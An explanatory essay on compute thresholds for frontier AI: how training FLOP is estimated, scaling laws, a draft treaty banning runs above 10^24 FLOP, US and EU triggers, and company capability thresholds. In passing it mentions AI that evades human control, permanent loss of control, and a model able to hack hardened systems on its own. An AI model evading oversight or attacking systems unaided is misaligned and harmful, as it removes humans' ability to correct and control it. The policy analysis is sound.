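# How close current frontier AI models are to dangerous capabilities, and what that implies for limits on training compute

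## Training compute, scaling laws and three kinds of threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, and some proposed treaties would forbid training beyond such a threshold. The people who choose the number look partly at existing models. If models trained with a certain amount of compute can already do alarming things, they reason, then dangerous models are near and the limit should be set near that amount. This argument mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that perform at or near the best level available at the time. It depends on what those models can do and how closely ability follows compute.

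A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training, which takes weeks or months of computation on a huge and varied body of data, gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples or by rewarding good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. The computation used to run the finished model is called inference compute. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more inference compute and can solve harder problems. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which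 gives the student much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute.

### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of the numbers computers use for fractions. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, and a chip or data centre by its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A legal cap on FLOP/s restricts how large a computing cluster may be, while a cap on FLOP restricts what anyone may train on it. Some of the treaty proposals tabulated in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would cap both.

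Nobody counts the operations one by one. For most language models a rule of thumb is enough:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more per parameter. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is a small share of the total unless the model reads very long texts at once.

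DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good worked example because its makers published the inputs. According to DeepSeek (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. Idle parameters cost no operations, so N is the active number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

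That is about 17,000 A100s running at full speed for a week. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula gives about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* let developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak achieved in practice. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, so the 6ND estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is about a third of the 989 trillion FLOP/s that the Commission takes as the peak for a closely related chip. The Commission assumes half in its own examples, which would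 give about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, some 44 per cent more than 6ND. That gap is larger than the 30 per cent error the Commission tolerates, so a developer who uses this method should measure the share of peak speed its chips achieved rather than assume one.

Deciding which compute to include is harder than multiplying the figures. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for failed experiments does not count, and neither does compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. DeepSeek-V3 got part of its reasoning ability by distillation from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so under these rules V3's total would exclude the compute used to train R1.

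In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the known scaling laws describe pre-training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute. For example, post-training accounted for 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. But Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, so a count limited to pre-training now misses more of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute rules, found none that attaches a duty to inference.

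### From compute to loss

During pre-training the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law relates this number to the resources spent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states the simplest form:

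L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls towards the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an α of about 0.05 for compute that is used well. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. If the loss starts at 2.0, the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5 to about 17 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The gains were small but very regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

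The early laws misjudged how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go to size, with data growing only as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in proportion, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, so the same amount of compute had already produced models of clearly different ability. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out the parameters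 that turn tokens into numbers, which are a large share of the total in small models. Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model costs less to run. One of the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter.

A scaling law is a curve fitted to experimental results, and careless experiments can fail to reveal it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters while varying the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer picks before training. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1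 per cent at 134 million, so larger models were less sensitive to tuning. Bad tuning is therefore probably a minor source of error for frontier models, and the link from compute to loss is the best-supported part of the argument.

### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may depend on a tiny fraction of that text, so loss can fall smoothly while the skill stays absent or appears quickly. Loss is an even worse guide to performance on long tasks, because every step has to be right and a modest improvement per step can greatly raise the success rate. On a fifty-step task, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about 0.5 per cent of its attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 60 per cent. Heim and Koessler similarly attribute apparent jumps in ability to all-or-nothing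 measures, such as whether a mathematical answer is exactly correct.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 standard tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The results also depended on details of the set-up. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one research group's models followed a clean trend and another group's did not. The share of predictable tests could differ in other studies, because some irregular trends appeared only when the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and the paper acknowledges that better methods may remove part of the problem. Even so, 39 per cent is a poor record for predicting a particular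 ability from a planned amount of compute.

Models that reach the same loss after pre-training on the same data have much the same abilities, whatever their size or design, and the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on this regularity. It applies only to models with the same pre-training data, and although it helps in comparing two existing models, it does not help much in forecasting what the next one will do. Changing how a model is used can also bring out an ability without any change in training. Bengio and colleagues cite models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

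### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A rule can set a threshold for training compute, capability or harm. A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, leads a developer or regulator to require safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, offers the example of a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

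A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might set the maximum number of percentage points that a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

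| | What it measures | When anyone can measure it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations spent on training | Estimate before training, firmer figure afterwards | In principle, whoever supplies the chips |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Once there is a model to test | The developer, and outside testers with access |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | Only with an account of how the ability would lead to harm | Nobody reliably yet |

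Risk matters most, but it is the hardest of these to estimate. Aviation regulators have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but no such record exists for harms like an epidemic started with the help of a chatbot. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to decide mainly by capability. By 2025, capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. However, a company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, with no common scale of harm, may accept far more risk in one field than in the other.

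### Why regulators turn to compute

A capability test needs a finished or half-finished model, which could already be stolen or misused. Compute can be estimated earlier. A developer planning a training run has chosen N and D, so it can calculate 6ND before training starts. Heim and Koessler point out that developers make this estimate anyway, because a run costs millions of dollars. A regulator who learns the figure in advance can ask for tighter security while training is still under way.

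Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model or its training data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

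Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to reduce artificially. A developer could tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but with given methods it cannot cut the compute without getting a weaker model. As methods improve, though, the compute needed for a given ability falls. Using more compute also costs more money, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, at a price they call optimistic. That looks low, since DeepSeek valued the pre-training of V3 at $5.3 million, which works out at about $16 million for 10^25 FLOP.

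Despite these advantages, compute is only indirectly related to risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each correlation is imperfect, which leaves compute a "very crude proxy for risk". As a hypothetical example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

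Their remedy is to use compute as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, without presuming that every large platform does harm. A compute threshold would identify which models to test, and the results would determine which safeguards to require. The general principle is that the cruder the measure, the lighter and less final the duty attached to it should be.

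Reporting and testing requirements fit that principle well, but a ban on training above a certain number of FLOP does not. Supporters of a ban can reply that tests come too late if the danger begins during training or if someone steals the model. Even Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures tied to compute, so long as regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary. But models that are never trained can't be tested to see whether the ban was needed. Its supporters therefore need some other reason to think that models above the limit would be dangerous, and they look for evidence in what models below it can already do.

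## How existing models are used to argue for a compute limit

Let C stand for an amount of training compute and K for a set of abilities. The argument from existing models to a limit then has four steps:

1. Models trained with about C operations have abilities K.
2. K is at or near a dangerous level.
3. Later models will reach K with less than C operations.
4. So a limit meant to prevent danger belongs at or below C.

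Supporting the opening claim requires knowing how many operations were used to train a particular model and what that model can do. One model is enough to show that C operations can produce K, but it does not show that fewer operations would fail. The argument should therefore use the model that reached K with the least compute, which may not be the largest or best known. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and another trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can both do something dangerous, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would still allow anyone to train the second model again.

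The phrase "at or near" in step 2 covers two different cases. If K is already dangerous, a limit at C comes too late for the models that have it. People can keep running them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that rules would then have to cover running models as well as training them. If K is only near a dangerous level, a limit at C may come in time, but judging this requires an estimate of how much more compute would make a model dangerous. A model that would need 100 times the compute leaves a much larger margin than one that would need only double. Such estimates are shaky because past attempts to predict particular abilities from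 compute have a poor record.

Step 3 needs a rate. If the compute required for K falls by a factor g each year, and the limit has to last t years without revision, then the limit L that keeps new models at or below K is:

L = C / g^t

Scher and colleagues set g to three, a historical average, so a limit that must last two years should start at a ninth of C. They warn that progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

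Even if all of this holds, the conclusion is only that the limit should be at or below C. That is as consistent with a limit of 10^20 FLOP as with 10^24, because a lower limit always looks safer when danger is the only consideration. A reason not to set the limit lower has to come from elsewhere, such as the value of the models it would prevent. The conclusion also assumes that training compute is the main route to K, an assumption weakened by both distillation and long reasoning at inference.

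### A draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 is the most complete attempt to set numerical compute limits based on this kind of reasoning. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the text defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

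A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. Its main purpose is to stop people from greatly improving models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them are open-weight. The treaty lets people keep using these models.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore infer safe amounts of compute from the performance of existing models. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, and monitoring would begin there. The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, just below the compute used to train three models that were close to the frontier in 2025: DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI (5 × 10^24).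 They do not expect models trained below this limit with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and they want a buffer in case methods improve. They describe the thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons at greater length. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws are not enough to determine this, because they assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. The institute admits that adopting its numbers would be a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence.

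It also says that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of AI speeding up AI development. So the treaty does not quite follow the four steps above. It relies mainly on K still being safe. If models trained with C operations are harmless, and the limit is far enough below C to allow for better methods, then new models should be harmless too.

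This version instead requires evidence that models at the reference level are harmless even with good tools, further training and plenty of inference compute. A clean record so far is weak evidence of that, and the institute lists poor elicitation (failing to bring out the most a model can do) among the faults of current testing. This version also leaves open how much higher the limit could safely go. The institute hopes that the unacceptable level lies above the best models of 2025, but does not know how far above, and recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution.

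### How large the margin is

The margin depends heavily on which model serves as the reference. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article from a technology-policy think tank, identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. At the treaty's assumed rate of a threefold fall each year, the compute needed to match each model would be:

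| Reference model | Training compute (FLOP) | One year after release | Two years after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Grok 3 | over 10^26 | over 3.3 × 10^25 | over 1.1 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so on these figures a developer could match it within the limit by early 2026. The institute imagined the treaty taking effect between late 2026 and late 2027. By then, as Scher and colleagues expect, the limit would allow models better than V3. But a developer held to 10^24 FLOP could not match Grok 3 until about 2029.

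The institute's judgement that frontier models were not yet dangerous covers models of both sizes. The limit differs by a factor of thirty depending on which size is the reference, and that choice depends on how cautious one wants to be, not on the evidence about danger. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake hard. That is a good reason to stop early if the cliff is real, but not a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Stopping a car also has almost no downside, whereas the institute concedes that too low a threshold would leave a huge amount of value unused.

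The treaty also bans research into better training methods, and the compute limit can't be judged apart from that ban. If the ban worked, the compute needed for K would stop falling once the treaty took effect, and the margin would have to cover only earlier progress and whatever leaked out afterwards. If it failed, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit.

Scher and colleagues point to earlier treaties that set numerical caps, some of them below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These precedents show that governments can agree on a number, but they are less help in choosing one for AI. Unlike a kiloton, which measures the explosion itself, a FLOP measures an input, and the same amount of that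 input yields a more capable model every year.

### The limits in terms of chips

Under the treaty, anyone may keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. An H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. At half of the 8-bit peak, 16 of them deliver:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

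They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Both results agree with those of Scher and colleagues. With 16-bit numbers, the times double to about two weeks and four years.

The chip limit and the training ban therefore work together fairly well. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach the banned level of training compute only with a run of unprecedented length, which the institute thinks others might detect. The post-training limit is easier to break. In principle, someone could download a strong open-weight model and use the same 16 chips to reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

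Much useful post-training would fall well below that limit. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP if each chip-hour delivered as much compute as in pre-training. That is below the level at which the treaty requires a report. Newer methods may need much more compute, but the treaty still restricts making new models much more tightly than improving old ones.

There are also practical reasons not to set the thresholds lower. The institute set the monitoring level high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. It admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, and a lower chip limit would make the search even harder.

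### Another route to a number

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes halting training above a compute ceiling. Regulators would adjust the ceiling when a broad set of ability tests shows that a new model has reached an earlier standard of performance with less compute. The proposal does not rely on tests of dangerous abilities to trigger the halt, because such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

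This turns step 3 into a procedure, and K no longer has to be dangerous because it is only a fixed mark for measuring progress. But the procedure does not set the initial ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP, but in those proposals crossing it leads to closer scrutiny rather than a halt.

### Numbers that trigger scrutiny

The main legal triggers for extra duties appear in the Center for Data Innovation's article and in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal:

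| Rule | Trigger (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Issued in 2023, since revoked |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Draft in the US House of Representatives |

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered the leading models of its day, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate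 a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold was therefore an estimate of where the frontier lay and didn't involve a finding that GPT-4 was dangerous.

President Biden's order set its compute threshold above every known model, at roughly five times the compute of GPT-4, to cover the next generation. The order listed dangers including help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and AI that evades human control, but the threshold was based on the size of existing models.

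The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for biology, since specialised models can be dangerous with far less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons. No single compute limit therefore covers every dangerous capability, and a limit derived from general-purpose models would miss a tool like MegaSyn.

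The states kept the 10^26 threshold after President Trump revoked the order. Their laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's law originally covered distilled models and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

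The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. It also notes that a threshold set to cover a handful of models will soon cover many more, citing a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This is a serious fault in a rule meant only for frontier models, but it would matter much less in a rule meant to cover every dangerous model, because if 200 models were dangerous, the rule should cover them all.

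### The American bills of late 2026

A draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in October 2026 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks questioned whether that figure still marks the frontier and warned that the draft would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the same draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Both complaints can be right, because a low threshold can bring many developers under a law that requires little of them.

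As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act tied its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December there was a revised version, along with two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before release. All three would let the government act on what it learns about a particular model, which a compute filter leaves to a later stage.

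The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so the Center could eventually impose something close to a compute limit. It would then have to decide how high to set the limit, and the models that exist at the time would be the natural starting point.

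A ban can also be defined without a compute threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they unveiled in September 2026, defines the systems to be banned by their abilities. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a narrower wording, under which a system must exceed human cognitive ability. The difference is large because a model could match people at many tasks well before it surpassed them. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules.

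This bill bans models based on their abilities, so it doesn't rely on compute as a measure of danger. But a developer planning a training run could not be sure whether the resulting model would be legal, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Under a compute limit, the developer would know in advance whether the run was legal, though the limit may allow a dangerous model or ban a safe one.

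### Why a filter's number may not suit a ban

When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects this to be a small fraction of the cost of development. A ban on the same model would deprive everyone of its benefits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a model costs $5 million, giving up a useful model costs $5 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Reliable tests are then worth their cost if the chance of catastrophe is above one in two million, while a ban is worth its cost only if the chance is above one in 2,000. If danger rises with compute, the ban should therefore start at a higher compute level than the testing requirement. The treaty follows this order, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and prohibition from 10^24.

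When different regimes are compared, the ban falls below the filter rather than above it. The treaty's ban, at 10^24, is ten times lower than the European filter and a hundred times lower than the American one. Scher and colleagues set it that low because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, which makes the loss far larger than in the example, and because they do not think anyone could contain a dangerous model for long enough to test it. Someone who rejects either view will find 10^24 much too low for a ban. Whether or not one accepts these views, the European choice of 10^25 does not show that a ban at 10^25 would be moderate, or that models become dangerous there.

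The two kinds of rule also treat harmless models differently. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that regulators have no reason to cover general-purpose models well below the frontier for now, because such models have not yet posed extreme risks. Scher and colleagues also think that models of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP are not dangerous, but they would still ban training another. A filter can rely on today's evidence because regulators can revise it as the evidence changes. The treaty's ban might have to last for decades, and its supporters believe that a single failure could be fatal, so they consider what the same compute could produce with methods nobody has invented yet.

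Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold meant to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. But a ban meant to keep abilities below a fixed level has to lower its compute limit as methods improve, so one number will not suit both purposes for long.

The treatment of exceptions also differs. A European developer can argue that its large model is not among the most capable. Under the treaty, an unauthorised run above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Developers must ask the treaty body in advance for an exception, which it can approve for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

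A ban also gives developers a stronger reason than a filter does to get more out of less compute. A company just above a filter's threshold can accept the tests and continue, but under a ban it can progress only by improving its algorithms and data, distilling larger models or using more compute for inference. These all weaken the link between training compute and ability that the limit depends on, so Scher and colleagues combine their limit with a ban on research.

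A compute threshold can be used to select models for testing before anyone has agreed on what counts as dangerous, because the tests come later and regulators can argue over the results. Anyone setting a threshold for a ban has to decide what counts as dangerous first.

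## What counts as a dangerous capability, and what it means to be close to one

People in this debate use "dangerous" for at least four levels of ability. The lowest is giving meaningful help to a novice who wants to carry out an attack. A higher level is replacing a rare expert, or attacking without human guidance. Some writers reserve the word for models that can automate AI research, since these could soon produce something worse. Others mean a superintelligence able to defeat humanity. A compute limit meant to keep models from helping novices would be much lower than one meant to prevent superintelligence, so an argument based on existing models works only if "dangerous" means the same thing throughout.

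### The wording of company thresholds

The most precise definitions come from AI companies' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach.

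OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the High level "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, while one at the Critical level could open up unprecedented new ones. The wording of the main thresholds is as follows:

| Standard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a novice | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons | "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds expected harm at severe scale |
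| Expert or autonomous attack | Critical: exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm |
| Automated AI research | A separate category, AI Self-Improvement | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI |

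The thresholds in the table differ in baseline and scope. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is what a team could do with the best models of 2023. Its threshold covers only weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and it applies when a well-funded team no longer needs one of the few hundred specialists who could design such a weapon. Until 2026, Anthropic's corresponding threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes.

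The differences between the companies' policies are clearest for hacking. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model that works alone, while Google's cyber level requires only that the model give a human attacker enough help. The same model could therefore cross a hacking threshold at both companies but not at Anthropic, whose policy has none.

### AI research and superintelligence

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic explains the doubling in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If developers use three times as much compute each year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

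Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a much wider definition. Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

- it can directly cause catastrophic harm;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that does;
- someone could modify it to cause such harm directly;
- someone could modify it to help develop a system that does.

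In Barnett's judgement, existing systems meet none of these conditions.

The conditions about modification need to limit how much modification they allow. Without a limit, almost every large model would count as dangerous, because a developer could turn it into almost any other with enough further training. One candidate is the draft treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. A model would then count as catastrophically dangerous if further training within the cap could make it so.

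The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want the halt to come earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals. On their view, AI that helps novices do harm would be a reason for caution, but they argue for a ban lasting decades because of the risk of permanently losing control of AI.

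### One model measured against all four

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, rates differently under each standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the Critical level in hacking, which means it can attack well-protected computer systems on its own. OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, because it may be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. In AI self-improvement, Astra is below High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, and a superintelligence would have to go well beyond that level.

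Anthropic likewise treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help novices with known chemical and biological weapons, but finds that the model is "not close to" replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

So the four standards aren't steps on a single scale. Astra's hacking rating is little evidence of its skill in biology. Astra shows that models are already dangerous at hacking, but we would need different evidence to show that 10 or 100 times its compute would produce a superintelligence.

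### Crossed, ruled out, or neither

Much of the evidence that models have "approached" danger comes from companies that could not show their models were safe. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and filters. According to gentic.news, Anthropic was not sure the model had reached the threshold that required these protections. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and runs programs for users, as High in biology. OpenAI described this as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

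Both decisions were sensible, but neither was a finding that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the May 2025 version then in force, made little allowance for uncertainty. It let the company release a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold, or if they had passed one and the stricter safeguards were in place. A company unsure which case applied had good reason to install the safeguards anyway.

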